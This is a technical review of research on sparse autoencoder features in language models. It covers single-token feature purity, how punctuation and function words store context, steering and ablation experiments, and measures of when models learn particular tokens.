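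| Two highest activations | 10 and 6.5 | 8 and 7.6 |
| Lexical purity | 13/20 = 0.65 | 9/20 = 0.45 |
| Gap ratio | 3.5/10 = 0.35 | 0.4/8 = 0.05 |
| Result | passes | fails on both |

Purity depends only on a feature's strongest activations, so Feature A could also respond weakly to thousands of other tokens and still count as pure. It is also based on a word's form rather than its meaning, so a feature that fires on "bank" in both senses is lexically pure even though it mixes two concepts. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) therefore tests SAEs on words with several meanings.

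A feature can even fail on the gap ratio when its purity is perfect. If "the" fills all 20 slots and the two highest activations are 10 and 9.8, the purity is 1 but the gap is 0.02, so the feature fails.

Cho and colleagues also require the top token to be a complete word, which GPT-2's vocabulary marks with a leading space. This removes most punctuation as well as word fragments, because marks such as commas normally follow a word without a space.

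### How many features pass

The study covers 3.9 million features from public SAEs for six models. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, the number that pass depends heavily on the criteria:

| Minimum gap | Minimum purity | Complete word required | Features that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | no | 7,171 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | no | 4,227 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | yes | 364 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | yes | 148 |

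Cho and colleagues use the third row and report the 364 features as 1.48%, but they divide a count from all 12 layers by the 24,576 features of a single layer. The 364 features are 0.12% of the 294,912 features across all layers.

Of the 364 features, 331 (91%) are in layer 0, 17 are in layer 1, and no later layer has more than four. For these SAEs, layer 0 is the hidden state before the first attention layer, which holds only the current token's embedding row and a vector for its position in the text. Features for single tokens are easy to find there because there is little else to find, and the random-network controls showed that they don't require training the language model.

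Single-token features are also rarer in larger models. Counted the same way, their share is 0.47% for Gemma 2 2B and 0.14% for Gemma 2 9B. Part of this decline may come from the Gemma SAEs being narrower relative to their models. GPT-2's SAE has 32 times as many features as the model has dimensions, while the SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B have about seven and five times as many. Within GPT-2, widening the SAE from 4 to 32 times the model's dimensions raised the share from 0.8% to 1.48%. If the same trend held across models, the narrower SAEs would explain a drop to roughly 0.9%, but not to 0.14%.

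The decline reported for layer 0 alone is steeper, from 1.35% to 0.50% to 0.01%, but these figures seem to mix two detection methods. Cho and colleagues' second method compares a feature's direction in the SAE with the model's embedding rows, without using activations. It selects a feature if its cosine with the closest row is above 0.2 and exceeds its cosine with the second-closest row by a margin among the widest 1% in that layer. This method found 82 features in layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, which matches the reported 0.50%. It found 76 in layer 0 of the 9B model, or 0.46%, so by this measure there was hardly any decline between the two models.

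### Frequent tokens have more features, but fewer pure ones

In layer 0 of GPT-2, 66.5% of the single-token features stand for tokens at frequency ranks 1,000 to 10,000, which is 2.5 times the share among the other features (26.7%). Cho and colleagues call this range a "Goldilocks zone" and suggest that rare tokens have to share features, while the model can represent very common ones through context and combinations of features.

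But there are nine times as many tokens in that range as in the top 1,000. The last three columns below correct for this, assuming a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and counting every feature that failed the test as part of the comparison group.

| Frequency rank | Share of single-token features | Share of other features | Single-token features per 100 tokens | All features per token | Single-token features as a share of all |
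|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| top 1,000 | 5.7% | 20.4% | 1.9 | 5.0 | 0.4% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 66.5% | 26.7% | 2.4 | 0.7 | 3.3% |
| above 10,000 | 27.8% | 52.9% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7% |

Very common tokens are about as likely to have a single-token feature as tokens of medium frequency. The top 1,000 tokens have about 19 such features. At the medium-frequency group's rate they would have about 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Tokens in both groups are roughly ten times as likely as rare tokens to have a single-token feature. These results fit the capacity prediction reasonably well.

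The last column shows the opposite pattern. Only about one in 260 features whose top token is very common passes the test, compared with one in 30 for the middle group. Each very common token is the top token of about five features, but nearly all of these fail, either because they respond noticeably to something else or for another reason. So more frequent tokens tend to have less pure features, but they don't have less room, which is the quantity theory makes a prediction about.

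Function words are also well represented among single-token features, given that English has only a few hundred of them. They are perhaps 2% of GPT-2's vocabulary, even if every capitalised or unspaced spelling counts separately, but 22 of its 364 single-token features (6%) stand for function words. With the second detection method, they make up 4.6% of the single-token features pooled over six models, while content nouns make up 52%.

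A single feature's capacity and lexical purity can also differ, because capacity depends on how much its direction overlaps with others, while purity depends on which tokens activate it. In layer 0 of GPT-2, the directions of single-token features, which are the lexically purest, had an average cosine of 0.103 with one another, compared with 0.022 for the rest. A shared component, like the one in readout rows, could produce this overlap without making the features harder to read.

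### Does context lower purity?

Features for a common word like "the" might be impure because the word occurs in so many contexts, and an SAE has to represent whatever information from those contexts the hidden state contains.

This can't explain the figures for layer 0 of GPT-2, where no information has arrived from other positions yet, so occurrences of the same token differ only in their position vectors. Several features might each respond to "the" at different positions, or one might respond to "the" along with similar words, but the published counts don't show which.

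In later layers, the features of common words do divide by context. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes two features from an SAE with about 65,000 features, trained on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. One fires on "the" and "The" as ordinary definite articles. The other fires in possessive contexts, on tokens such as "whose" and the possessive "'s". In the paper's sample, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, and both fired at only seven of the same positions.

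Still, the two features add directions to the hidden state that have a cosine of 0.74. Zhang and Wang added each direction separately at positions where neither feature was active. Both raised the logit of a fixed target token, by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, and their effects on the model's output had a cosine of 0.94. The SAE seems to have assigned two features to nearly the same signal, at least for this output. Zhang and Wang call this *feature sharding*, a form of feature splitting in which two features fire in different contexts but write almost the same direction.

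Splitting doesn't have to lower lexical purity. If an SAE had one feature for "the" at the start of a sentence and another for "the" after a preposition, both could have a purity of 1. Purity falls when the feature for a context also fires on other words, as it does in the possessive context.

*Feature absorption* can also leave purity unchanged. It occurs when a feature for a general concept fails to fire on some specific cases because other features fire on them instead. For example, a feature for "the" might not fire in "the United States" if the SAE has a separate feature for that phrase. The general feature is still pure where it fires, but a researcher who used it to count definite articles would miss some. Purity measures how many of a feature's strongest activations belong to the token, not how many of the token's occurrences activate the feature.

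Neither sharding nor absorption is rare. Zhang and Wang looked at pairs of features that write similar directions. In 21.5% of the pairs, the two features fired at largely separate positions, as in sharding. In 15.3%, one feature fired mostly at positions where the other also fired, which is compatible with absorption.

### Does the sparsity penalty work against frequent features?

SAE training penalises feature activity, but this need not discourage a feature that fires on every "the", because the penalty and the reduction in error both grow with how often the feature fires. If "the" makes up 5% of the text, a dedicated feature incurs its penalty on 5% of positions and improves the rebuilt hidden state at those same positions. When the penalty or cap applies to the number of active features, representing "the" with one feature incurs a smaller penalty, or uses less of the cap, than combining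 several.

Zhang and Wang explain why sparsity rules out features that are active at most positions. Hidden states cluster around a common mean direction, so a feature whose detecting direction was close to the mean would fire almost everywhere. Training therefore keeps the directions that detect features nearly perpendicular to the mean. A firing rate of 5% is far below the rates this rules out.

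A fixed target for firing frequency would be a greater problem. If every feature had to fire on 0.1% of positions, covering all occurrences of "the" would take about 50 features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) uses target frequencies in training, but sets different targets for different groups of features because a single target doesn't account for the diversity of features.

*Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) provides evidence that SAEs favour common tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm examined the same family of GPT-2 SAEs as Cho and colleagues and fed the model single tokens without context. In layers 5, 8 and 11, the SAE rebuilt a token's hidden state more accurately the more frequent the token was. Common inputs also activated fewer features. Dooms and Wilhelm conclude that the most common tokens take up a whole feature, while less common ones share features with tokens of similar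 meaning. They attribute this to the training data, in which some short sequences appear more than a million times as often as others.

They estimate that 35% to 45% of the features mostly rebuild common single tokens. Cho and colleagues count one single-token feature among the 24,576 in layer 8. Both results can be right, because a feature may respond strongly to "the" presented alone and still have a mixture of tokens among its 20 strongest activations in ordinary text, where context also affects the hidden state. It may also have a gap ratio below 0.3. SAE size matters too. Dooms and Wilhelm found that features in medium-sized SAEs tended to respond to several tokens each, while those in larger ones became specific to a few.

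They also tried a *tokenized* SAE, which adds a learned vector for the current token directly to the rebuilt hidden state so that the features only need to represent the rest. At the same accuracy, it needed about 25% fewer active features, and fewer than 5% of its features responded to any single token on its own. This is good evidence that many ordinary SAE features exist to rebuild common tokens, whatever their purity.

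### The test itself may disadvantage "the"

The criteria for single-token features could also create some of the pattern, depending on what fills the 20 slots. If the slots hold different vocabulary entries, "the" could never fill the 12 that a purity of 0.6 requires, because it has only about six spellings in GPT-2 ("the", "The" and "THE", each with and without a leading space). "Follow" has many inflected forms, and its purity is 1.00 in the published examples.

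If the slots hold separate occurrences in a text, a feature for a common token can easily meet the purity criterion but not the gap ratio criterion. At layer 0, a clean feature for "the" responds almost equally to each occurrence, so its two highest activations are nearly the same and it fails the gap ratio criterion. A token that appears only once in the sampled text avoids this problem, but the other slots are then hard to fill.

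The published examples don't show which version Cho and colleagues used. They include purities such as 0.81 and 0.87, which 20 equal slots cannot produce. Since 22 function-word features passed, their procedure must be more lenient than either strict version. A fairer test for common words would measure the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its main token. This wouldn't require inflected forms or a gap between the top two slots.

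### Features that account for most of the activation

Zhang and Wang avoided fixed thresholds. They evaluated more than 600 SAEs and ranked each one's features by *dominance*, the average share of total activation that a feature supplies. For each feature they sampled, a language model wrote a description from examples. A second model, given only that description and three new texts, ranked the texts by how strongly they should activate the feature. Guessing would give the right order one time in six.

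For the most dominant quarter of features, the ranking was right 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small but statistically clear, and 65.2% of the SAEs showed it. The gap was about five to six percentage points for two popular designs, TopK and BatchTopK, and absent for Gated and JumpReLU. Dominant features also had more near-copies of their directions elsewhere in the SAE.

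A feature for a common token would probably be dominant, so the lower purity of dominant features could partly reflect token frequency. But dominance also depends on how strongly a feature fires, and firing frequency isn't the whole cause, because the deficit remained when Zhang and Wang compared features that fired about equally often. They also did not sort features by token, so some dominant features may respond to position or general topic rather than to any word.

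Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, roughly measure how much the most active units overlap between grammatical categories. For each of four parts of speech, they took the 80 units with the highest average activation, then divided the number of units common to all four sets by the number in any of them. This overlap was about 38% in Gemma 2 2B itself, about 18% in an SAE with 16,000 features, and lower still in one with 65,000. An SAE therefore separates grammatical categories better than the model's own coordinates do, but many of its most active features are shared by all four. Choosing units by average activation favours those that fire on nearly everything, so we can infer little from the 18% overlap about a feature for "of" in particular.

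### Punctuation

There is little direct evidence on punctuation. The complete-word rule excludes most punctuation from the GPT-2 counts, and Cho and colleagues do not list it among their five largest categories in the pooled results.

Clean punctuation features exist. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports features that fire only on full stops, only on line breaks, and only on "the". The paper's best-documented example is an apostrophe feature. Apostrophes account for most of its activations, especially the strong ones, but other punctuation marks appear among the weak ones, so a measure that uses only the top 20 slots would overstate the feature's purity.

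The same SAE has two more apostrophe features for particular contexts, one for forms such as "I'll" and "they'll" and another for "don't" and "won't". "The" is split in the same way, and again each feature is close to pure. But the researchers searched for features that respond to a small set of tokens, so we can't infer from these examples how pure a typical punctuation feature is.

*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes a cluster of punctuation features that includes one for sentence endings such as full stops and ellipses, one for a broader range of sentence boundaries, and others for dashes and list markers. Some of these features represent a function that several marks share. An "end of sentence" feature represents a clear concept, but it would have low lexical purity if full stops, question marks and exclamation marks filled its top slots equally.

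Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, report a "symbolic purity" of 0.78 for GPT-2 features from layer 6. That figure measures how far the features in a cluster share a label, not how far one feature responds to one mark. They used artificial text full of code, web addresses and file paths, and about three quarters of the selected features got the label "symbolic".

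### Removing a feature

A feature can be impure and still affect the model's output. Cho and colleagues tested this by *ablation*, subtracting a feature's contribution from the hidden state wherever the feature was active and measuring the change in the logit of the feature's own token. They compared each single-token feature with randomly chosen features of similar strength from the same SAE. Removing the single-token feature lowered the logit significantly more than removing the controls did in 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and SAE.

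Function words stood out. Removing one of their features lowered the logit by 0.220 on average, against 0.063 for content nouns. The change exceeded 0.1 for 38% of the function-word features and 13% of the noun features. (Numbers and digits had the largest average, 0.522.)

These averages pool six models and many layers, and the effect of removing a feature varies widely among them. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect was about 13 times as large in the last quarter of the layers as in the first. If function-word features were more common in late layers, that alone could produce the difference. Cho and colleagues do not report the comparison within single layers. Most effects are also small. The median change for single-token features in Gemma 2 2B was 0.0024, which alters a token's odds by about a quarter of one percent.

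A lower logit may also do no harm. When a feature fires because the current token is "the", the test measures how strongly the model predicts "the" as the *next* token. English almost never has "the" twice in a row, so lowering that logit would slightly improve the prediction. In late layers, a feature may instead fire because the model is about to output "the", and then the lower logit does matter. The test could also miss a feature's main effect. Removing the 2023 apostrophe feature mostly reduced the prediction of "s", and measuring the apostrophe's own logit would not show this.

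Geometry explains some of the effect. The second detection method selects features whose directions line up with a token's embedding row. Gemma uses the same table for embedding and readout, so subtracting such a direction near the end of the model lowers the token's logit almost automatically. To check this, Cho and colleagues compared the single-token features with other features whose alignment was most similar. The single-token features still had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine cases, but close matches were hard to find. In layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B, the comparison features had about 70% of the effect of the single-token ones.

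### Different SAEs, different answers

The choice of SAE affects how many single-token features researchers find and what happens when they remove them. An earlier version of the study, *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, reports that such features were about 46 times as common in GemmaScope, Google's SAEs for Gemma, as in LlamaScope, a set for Llama models, and attributes the difference to their training objectives. The later version is more cautious about this explanation because the models, tokenizers and training data also differ.

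The gap is much smaller with the second detection method, which classifies 0.55% of the features for Gemma 2 9B and 0.27% of those for Llama 3.1 8B as single-token. Cho and colleagues say that a conversion step in LlamaScope changed its activation values, which makes the first method unreliable there. But the second method can select at most about 1% of a layer's features, so it is less impressive that six of eight SAE designs tested on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B had between 0.92% and 0.99%.

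Removing a single-token feature from LlamaScope left the token's rank among the model's predictions at that layer within twice its previous value for 96–98% of features. In GemmaScope the figure was 62–71% for the two Gemma 2 models and 91% for Gemma 3 1B. When the rank changes this little, other features probably carry the same information. Comparisons on the same model only slightly narrow down the cause of these differences. For matched tokens, removing BatchTopK features did more damage than removing GemmaScope's, which use JumpReLU. But with the model, layer and dictionary width held fixed, removing JumpReLU features did more damage than removing TopK ones.

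Function words are especially sensitive to the choice of SAE. Cho and colleagues matched features for the same token in two SAE families on Gemma 2 2B, then removed each feature and counted how many later layers this disturbed. The two counts agreed to within two layers for 93% of the pairs from code and mathematics, but for only 29% of the function-word pairs. They suggest that frequent words have several features that can share a role, and that different SAEs divide that role differently. This fits the five features per common token in GPT-2. However, the function-word group has only 21 distinct tokens, and the example Cho and colleagues discuss is "al", from "et al.", which is not really a function word.

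*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds learned substantially different features. Later work by Gerasimov and others found that the features that vary between seeds contribute little to rebuilding the hidden state or to predictions.

Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead. They compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million tokens and counted the features that had a close counterpart. Only 2% did after 5 million tokens of training, and 29% after 50 million, although these SAEs rebuilt the hidden states almost as well. None of these studies reports stability by token frequency, but common tokens make up a large share of the training data, which suggests that their features are among the stable ones. If so,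 the purity of those features should change little from run to run.

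## What the model stores at punctuation and function words

The hidden state at a comma starts out as little more than the comma's embedding row, and attention layers then add information from earlier in the text. Halfway through the model, the hidden state might be

h = w_comma + f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

where the extra terms stand for features such as "this passage is about Russia". How cleanly the model represents the comma depends on the direction w_comma. What the model stores at the comma is everything else in the sum.

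Storing a lot of context at function words is useful because the model predicts the next token from the hidden state at the current one. "Barack" alone nearly determines the next token, but thousands of nouns could follow "the", so the model needs information from elsewhere in the text. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) measures how much the output of Llama 3.2 1B changes when a word replaces a blank, and finds that rarer words have a larger effect. It suggests that frequent words need to absorb context to contribute as much. However, rare words often consist of several tokens, which gives them more chances to affect the output.

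*The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) tests more directly whether function words absorb context, by measuring how well the average hidden state of a document's function words identifies its topic. In ModernBERT and BigBird, content words were already highly informative in the earliest layers, and function words closed much of the gap in later ones. Both models read in both directions, so their function words can absorb context from later words as well as earlier ones, whereas a model that predicts the next token can only use earlier ones.

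### Counting the features that a few tokens activate

Zhang, Lin and Li (2025), in *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens*, propose that function tokens activate the features of the context that best predict what comes next. (They add a separate claim about pretraining.)

They defined function tokens by frequency alone, adding the most common tokens in a billion-token sample of pretraining text until the set covered 40% of all occurrences. This took only 122 tokens. Most are punctuation marks and grammatical words, but the set also includes all ten digits, "people", "time" and "said", so the results are about frequent tokens in general.

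To count features, Zhang and colleagues ran about five million tokens of text through Gemma 2 9B and applied SAEs with 1,048,576 features each at three layers. They linked a token to a feature if the feature was active at least once at that token. A handful of tokens reached most of the features:

| Tokens included | Layer 9 | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 23% | 51% | 37% |
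| Full stop and comma | 32% | 62% | 50% |
| Full stop, comma and "the" | 37% | 67% | 55% |
| Ten most frequent tokens | 49% | 76% | 68% |

These percentages are hard to interpret because a single activation is enough to link a token to a feature. If full stops make up 2.3% of the text, as in the billion-token sample, they occur about 115,000 times in five million tokens, while a one-in-a-million token occurs five times. With 50 features active at each position, the rare token could be linked to at most 250 features, however much context it carried, but the full stop would have nearly six million chances to be linked to one. A fair comparison would use the same number of positions for each token, and Zhang and colleagues don't report doing this.

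The change between layers is more informative, because the full stop is equally common in all of them. Its share rises from 23% at layer 9 to 51% at layer 20, as we would expect if attention layers had added context. But SAEs for different layers can also activate different numbers of features at a time, which would change the share too.

### Steering at the last line break

Zhang and colleagues also followed individual features through a prompt. They told the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to answer in Chinese and asked for the capital of Russia. A "speak Chinese" feature activated at the word "Chinese", and a Russia feature at "Russia". The features activated again at later tokens such as "the" and a line break. When the prompt asked about the UK instead, a UK feature was active at the same function tokens.

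They then tested whether these features affect the answer. The formatted prompt ends with a line break, and at that position they changed the hidden state to

h + αdᵢ

where dᵢ is the feature's direction in the SAE and α sets the strength. Asked where Mount Fuji is, the model normally answered "Japan". With the "speak Chinese" feature added, it gave the Chinese word for Japan. With the Russia feature, it answered "Russia", and with the Chinese and UK features together, it gave the Chinese word for the UK. Adding the Russia feature to "Tell me a university" produced "Moscow State University", so the feature does more than raise the score of one word.

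This is good evidence about what the features mean, but much weaker evidence that function tokens have a special role. A model always produces the first token of its answer from the last position in the prompt, whichever token is there. Steering at a content word in the same position might work just as well, but the published experiments don't include that comparison.

### Rebuilding the preceding text

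If a position stores context, it should be possible to recover the preceding text from it. *LLM-Microscope* tests this by combining one token's hidden states from all layers into a single vector eᵢ. A trainable copy of the model receives this vector and learns to write out the text that came before. The score is

Cᵢ = −log P(t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁ | eᵢ)

where t₁ to tᵢ₋₁ are the preceding tokens. A low score means that the copy can rebuild them well.

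On passages from Wikipedia, determiners and punctuation had the lowest average scores in every model tested from the OPT, Phi and Llama families. Nouns were among the worst. The paper shows the distributions as histograms without figures for the gap, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the effect.

A low score shows what a trained decoder can recover, which may be more than the model uses. The token's identity could also help the decoder. For example, a full stop shows that a sentence has just ended, while a noun can follow many constructions. Comparing the score with that of a second decoder trained only on the token's identity could control for this advantage.

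The same researchers deleted these tokens from the input and measured accuracy on two benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong requires a model to find facts scattered through up to 4,000 tokens of distracting text. Averaging the published results over the four models gives:

| Deleted from the input | MMLU | BABILong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.3% | 38.7% |
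| Articles | 39.3% | 37.3% |
| Punctuation | 39.2% | 34.8% |
| Common function words | 35.1% | 32.9% |
| Common function words and punctuation | 34.1% | 31.6% |
| Only what GPT-4o judged safe to delete | 38.0% | 34.2% |

Deleting function words clearly hurts performance, but it also removes grammatical information and produces text unlike normal training data. Deleting an equal number of content words would have given a useful comparison. The small effect of deleting articles also fits poorly with the storage explanation, because determiners were among the best tokens for rebuilding the text. Perhaps neighbouring tokens store the same context when the articles are gone.

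### Is punctuation necessary?

Researchers can change the hidden states instead of the text. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on short logic problems such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" The models had to answer true, false or unknown, and reached 93% to 96% accuracy.

The researchers called punctuation *necessary* at a layer if accuracy collapsed when they set the hidden states at full stops and question marks to zero at that layer alone. They called it *sufficient* if accuracy stayed high when they kept only those hidden states and set the rest to zero.

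| Model | Parameters | Layers where punctuation is sufficient | Layers where it is both necessary and sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 7 to 11 | five of 12 |
| DeepSeek | 1.3 billion | first and last | one of 24 |
| Gemma | 2 billion | 12, 15 and 17 | none |

Much of the GPT-2 result comes from the question mark. In layer 4 and the last five layers, keeping only the question mark was enough to preserve accuracy, and removing it alone was enough to ruin accuracy. The example problems end with a question mark, so one would expect the answer to be at that position in late layers even if punctuation had no special role. The same reasoning makes the Gemma result puzzling, because removing the last position at a late layer should disrupt any model. The Gemma prompts may have ended with a different token.

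Full stops are better evidence for storage because they come earlier in the prompt. In GPT-2 they were necessary in layers 0 to 4, but not sufficient. This result is hard to interpret because the test sets hidden states to zero, which is an unusual value for them. With the full stops set to zero in layer 4, accuracy was high when few tokens besides the question mark were left intact, and it fell as the researchers restored more of the other tokens. Restoring information should not make a problem harder, so some of the lost accuracy probably came from the unusual mix of zeroed and intact states.

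Swapping hidden states between prompts avoids setting them to zero. The researchers replaced the state at the first full stop, after "Dave is nice", with the state at the full stop after "Ben is purple", then asked the model whether Ben was purple. In GPT-2, the share of answers that followed the swapped-in sentence peaked at layer 4. By that layer, swapping the states at the sentence's words had lost most of its effect, which suggests that the information had moved to the full stop. In DeepSeek, the share jumped from about 20% to about 60% at layer 4, then fell back. In Gemma, swapping the full stop's state made almost no difference.

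It seems possible to recover context from punctuation and function words in many language models, but this doesn't show that the models depend on the context stored there. Gemma does not depend on it for this task. A model can store context at these tokens without depending on that copy if it keeps the same information at several positions, because losing one copy then does little harm. A result from GPT-2 is therefore a poor basis for predicting what happens in another model.

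The reason for the disagreement is unknown. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the cause could be Gemma's longer context window or its training by distillation (learning from a larger model's outputs). But the three models also differ in size and architecture, and the researchers fine-tuned all of GPT-2's weights but made only limited updates to the other two.

### A causal test on ordinary text

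The July 2026 paper *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* also finds large differences between models, this time on ordinary Wikipedia text. In one experiment, the researchers replaced all the prepositions in the stretch before a target word with line breaks and measured how far the target's probability fell. As a control, they replaced the same number of content words. They repeated this with stretches of different lengths, and with articles and punctuation instead of prepositions.

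Losing prepositions did more damage than losing content words at 16 of 21 lengths in OPT-1.3B, seven of 20 in GPT-2 and none in Llama 3.2 1B. Losing punctuation did more damage than the control at only one length in Llama and at none in the other two models. However, replacing commas with line breaks is a weak test of whether commas matter, because a line break is itself a structural token that might store context. The measured effects also varied by up to a factor of two between repeated runs.

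Another experiment tested whether function tokens help because other positions attend to them. The researchers added a constant to the score of every function token before the softmax in each attention layer, which increased the attention these tokens received by 16% to 24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or Llama 3.2 1B. In OPT-1.3B, losses at long distances cancelled out gains at short ones. Predictions got worse in Llama 3.2 3B, but the researchers ran it with only two random seeds.

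The researchers conclude that what function tokens' hidden states contain matters much more than how much attention those tokens receive. This seems too strong, because training has already adjusted how much attention each position gets, so adding more could fail to help even if the existing attention were essential. Blocking attention to these tokens would be a better test. The researchers also confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, although they measured its effects at distances of up to 90.

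A third experiment added commas between neighbouring content words to roughly mark clause boundaries. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, adding commas lowered the target's probability by 0.007, while inserting random content words lowered it by 0.029. Random words in random places are likely to disrupt a sentence more than commas at plausible boundaries, so the difference may not come from stored context.

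### Early in depth and early in training

A model gathers context at a position to predict the next token, and some predictions take more layers than others. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, traced predictions through GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They read a prediction from each layer's hidden state with a *tuned lens*, a translation map like those in the experiment with "London" and "伦敦", and found the earliest layer at which the model's final prediction ranked first.

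Determiners reached first place near layer 5 on average in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B. Prepositions and punctuation also reached it early, while nouns, verbs and adjectives reached it closer to layer 20.

This is partly because the early layers predict frequent tokens by default. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent in the vocabulary, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers changed almost 80% of these early predictions. If "the" ranks first nearly everywhere in the early layers, it will also rank first there in the cases where it is correct.

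Gupta and colleagues therefore also recorded when each prediction crossed a given rank for the last time, and found the same order. This check excludes predictions that were right early on, then dropped and later recovered, but not default guesses that happened to be right and that no later layer changed.

The lens itself could also favour common tokens. It is trained to match the model's final output, so when a hidden state contains little information, the lens does best by predicting from overall token frequencies. To check this, the researchers retrained it for Pythia-6.9B with the weight of "the" in the training loss reduced by a factor of 1,000, but "the" was still the second most common top-ranked token in early layers. This is fairly good evidence against a simple training bias, though it covers only one token.

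These results concern the token the model predicts, which is one position ahead of the token it has just read. In "on the mat", the model predicts "the" at the position of "on", and "mat" at the position of "the". Determiners can therefore be easy to predict, while the model needs many layers at a determiner's position to predict the noun that follows.

The layer at which a model predicts a token also doesn't show when in training it learned to do so. A model that predicts determiners in earlier layers did not necessarily learn to predict them first. Even a model with no layers can predict "Obama" after "Barack", but it still needs enough examples of a fairly rare name to learn this. Conversely, commas are extremely common, but deciding whether a comma or a full stop comes next may require a lot of context. Finding the order of learning requires checkpoints saved during training, and Gupta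 and colleagues studied finished models.

### Clean directions at crowded positions

Suppose 20 context features are active at a comma, each at strength 1. In 768 dimensions, their combined interference with the comma's direction would usually be small, so a later layer could still easily detect the comma. But an SAE that recovered every feature would show 21 active features, only one of which represented the comma, so the position would look mixed despite the low interference.

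Stored context can also lower the lexical purity of the features that represent it. If a Russia feature is active at "Russia" and again at "the" and a line break, its strongest activations may include all three tokens. It would then fail a test of lexical purity even though it represents a single concept. If its strongest activation were at "the", a researcher who labels features by their top token would count it as an impure feature for "the". This could contribute to the low purity of common tokens in later layers, though not in layer 0.

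Averaging a token's hidden states over many unrelated passages can separate the token's own direction from stored context. A feature that is active at 1% of commas adds only 1% of its usual strength to the average, while the comma's own direction remains at full strength. Context that most commas share would also remain. The method works less well for rare tokens, because a feature active at one of only five occurrences still contributes a fifth of its strength. A comparison of common and rare tokens would therefore need to average the same number of occurrences for each, or the rare tokens' averages would retain more context just because they covered fewer occurrences.

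## The order of learning seen in the model's predictions

Researchers estimate when a model learns a token by averaging the token's surprisal over many occurrences in unseen text at each checkpoint. They fit a smooth curve to these averages over the course of training and record the step at which the curve crosses a threshold, usually halfway between its starting and lowest values. They call this step the token's *age of acquisition*, a term from research on children.

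### How a comma passes the halfway mark

An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 gives every token about the same probability, so each token's surprisal starts at about log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits. Suppose commas make up 5% of the text and the finished model predicts them with an average surprisal of 3 bits. The halfway mark is then 9.3 bits. A model that ignores context and gives commas a probability of 5% at every position has already passed that mark, with a surprisal of 4.3 bits. Even a probability of about 0.16%, about a thirtieth of the commas' actual frequency, is enough to reach it.

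For a word that occurs once in 100,000 tokens, predicting from frequency alone gives a surprisal of 16.6 bits, which is higher than before training. If the word's final level is 8 bits, the halfway mark is 11.8 bits. To reach it, the model has to use context to give the word about 28 times its usual probability.

In the table below, the final levels are assumptions.

| Share of the text | Surprisal from frequency alone | Final level | Halfway mark | Does frequency alone pass it? |
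|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (comma) | 4.3 | 3 | 9.3 | yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 6 | 10.8 | yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 | 7 | 11.3 | no |
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 8 | 11.8 | no |

Frequency alone is enough for a token to pass if its final level is above 2u − log₂V, where u is the token's surprisal from frequency alone and V is the vocabulary size. Since a final level can't be below zero, any token that makes up more than 1/√V of the text will pass, however well the model eventually predicts it. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that threshold is 0.45%, which the comma, the full stop and the most common function words exceed.

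A study can therefore find that a model learns punctuation first even if the model has learned only that punctuation is common, and not where a comma belongs. A stricter cutoff hardly helps, because frequency alone takes the comma almost 90% of the way from its starting level to its final one. Measuring progress from the frequency-only level would be better, because the comma would then reach its halfway mark at 3.7 bits, which the model can achieve only by using context.

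### Frequency and word class

Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, applied the halfway method to 611 words from a checklist of young children's vocabulary. They trained two transformers, GPT-2 and BERT, and two LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time. GPT-2 and one LSTM predicted each word from the preceding context only, while BERT and the other LSTM used the context on both sides. At about 200 points in training, they averaged each word's surprisal over up to 512 occurrences, then fitted an S-shaped curve to that word's averages.

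The logarithm of a word's frequency explained 91% to 94% of the variation in age of acquisition, compared with 1% for children. The first words learned included "a", "and", "of", "the" and several pronouns, all from the most frequent 3%. Among the last were "giraffe", "popsicle" and "zebra". Some of this relationship comes from the measure itself, as the comma example shows.

Once Chang and Bergen controlled for frequency, function words were no longer learned first. The two models that used only the preceding context learned function words and nouns later than verbs and adjectives. In the other two, word class made no significant difference. This suggests that function words come first because they are common rather than because of their grammatical role.

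Chang and Bergen point out that ages of acquisition may have a floor. If the model passes the halfway mark for all very common words at about the same time, the most common ones will look late compared with a straight line fitted to the rest. Word class still had a significant effect when they fitted a curve instead, but the floor could have exaggerated the delay for function words.

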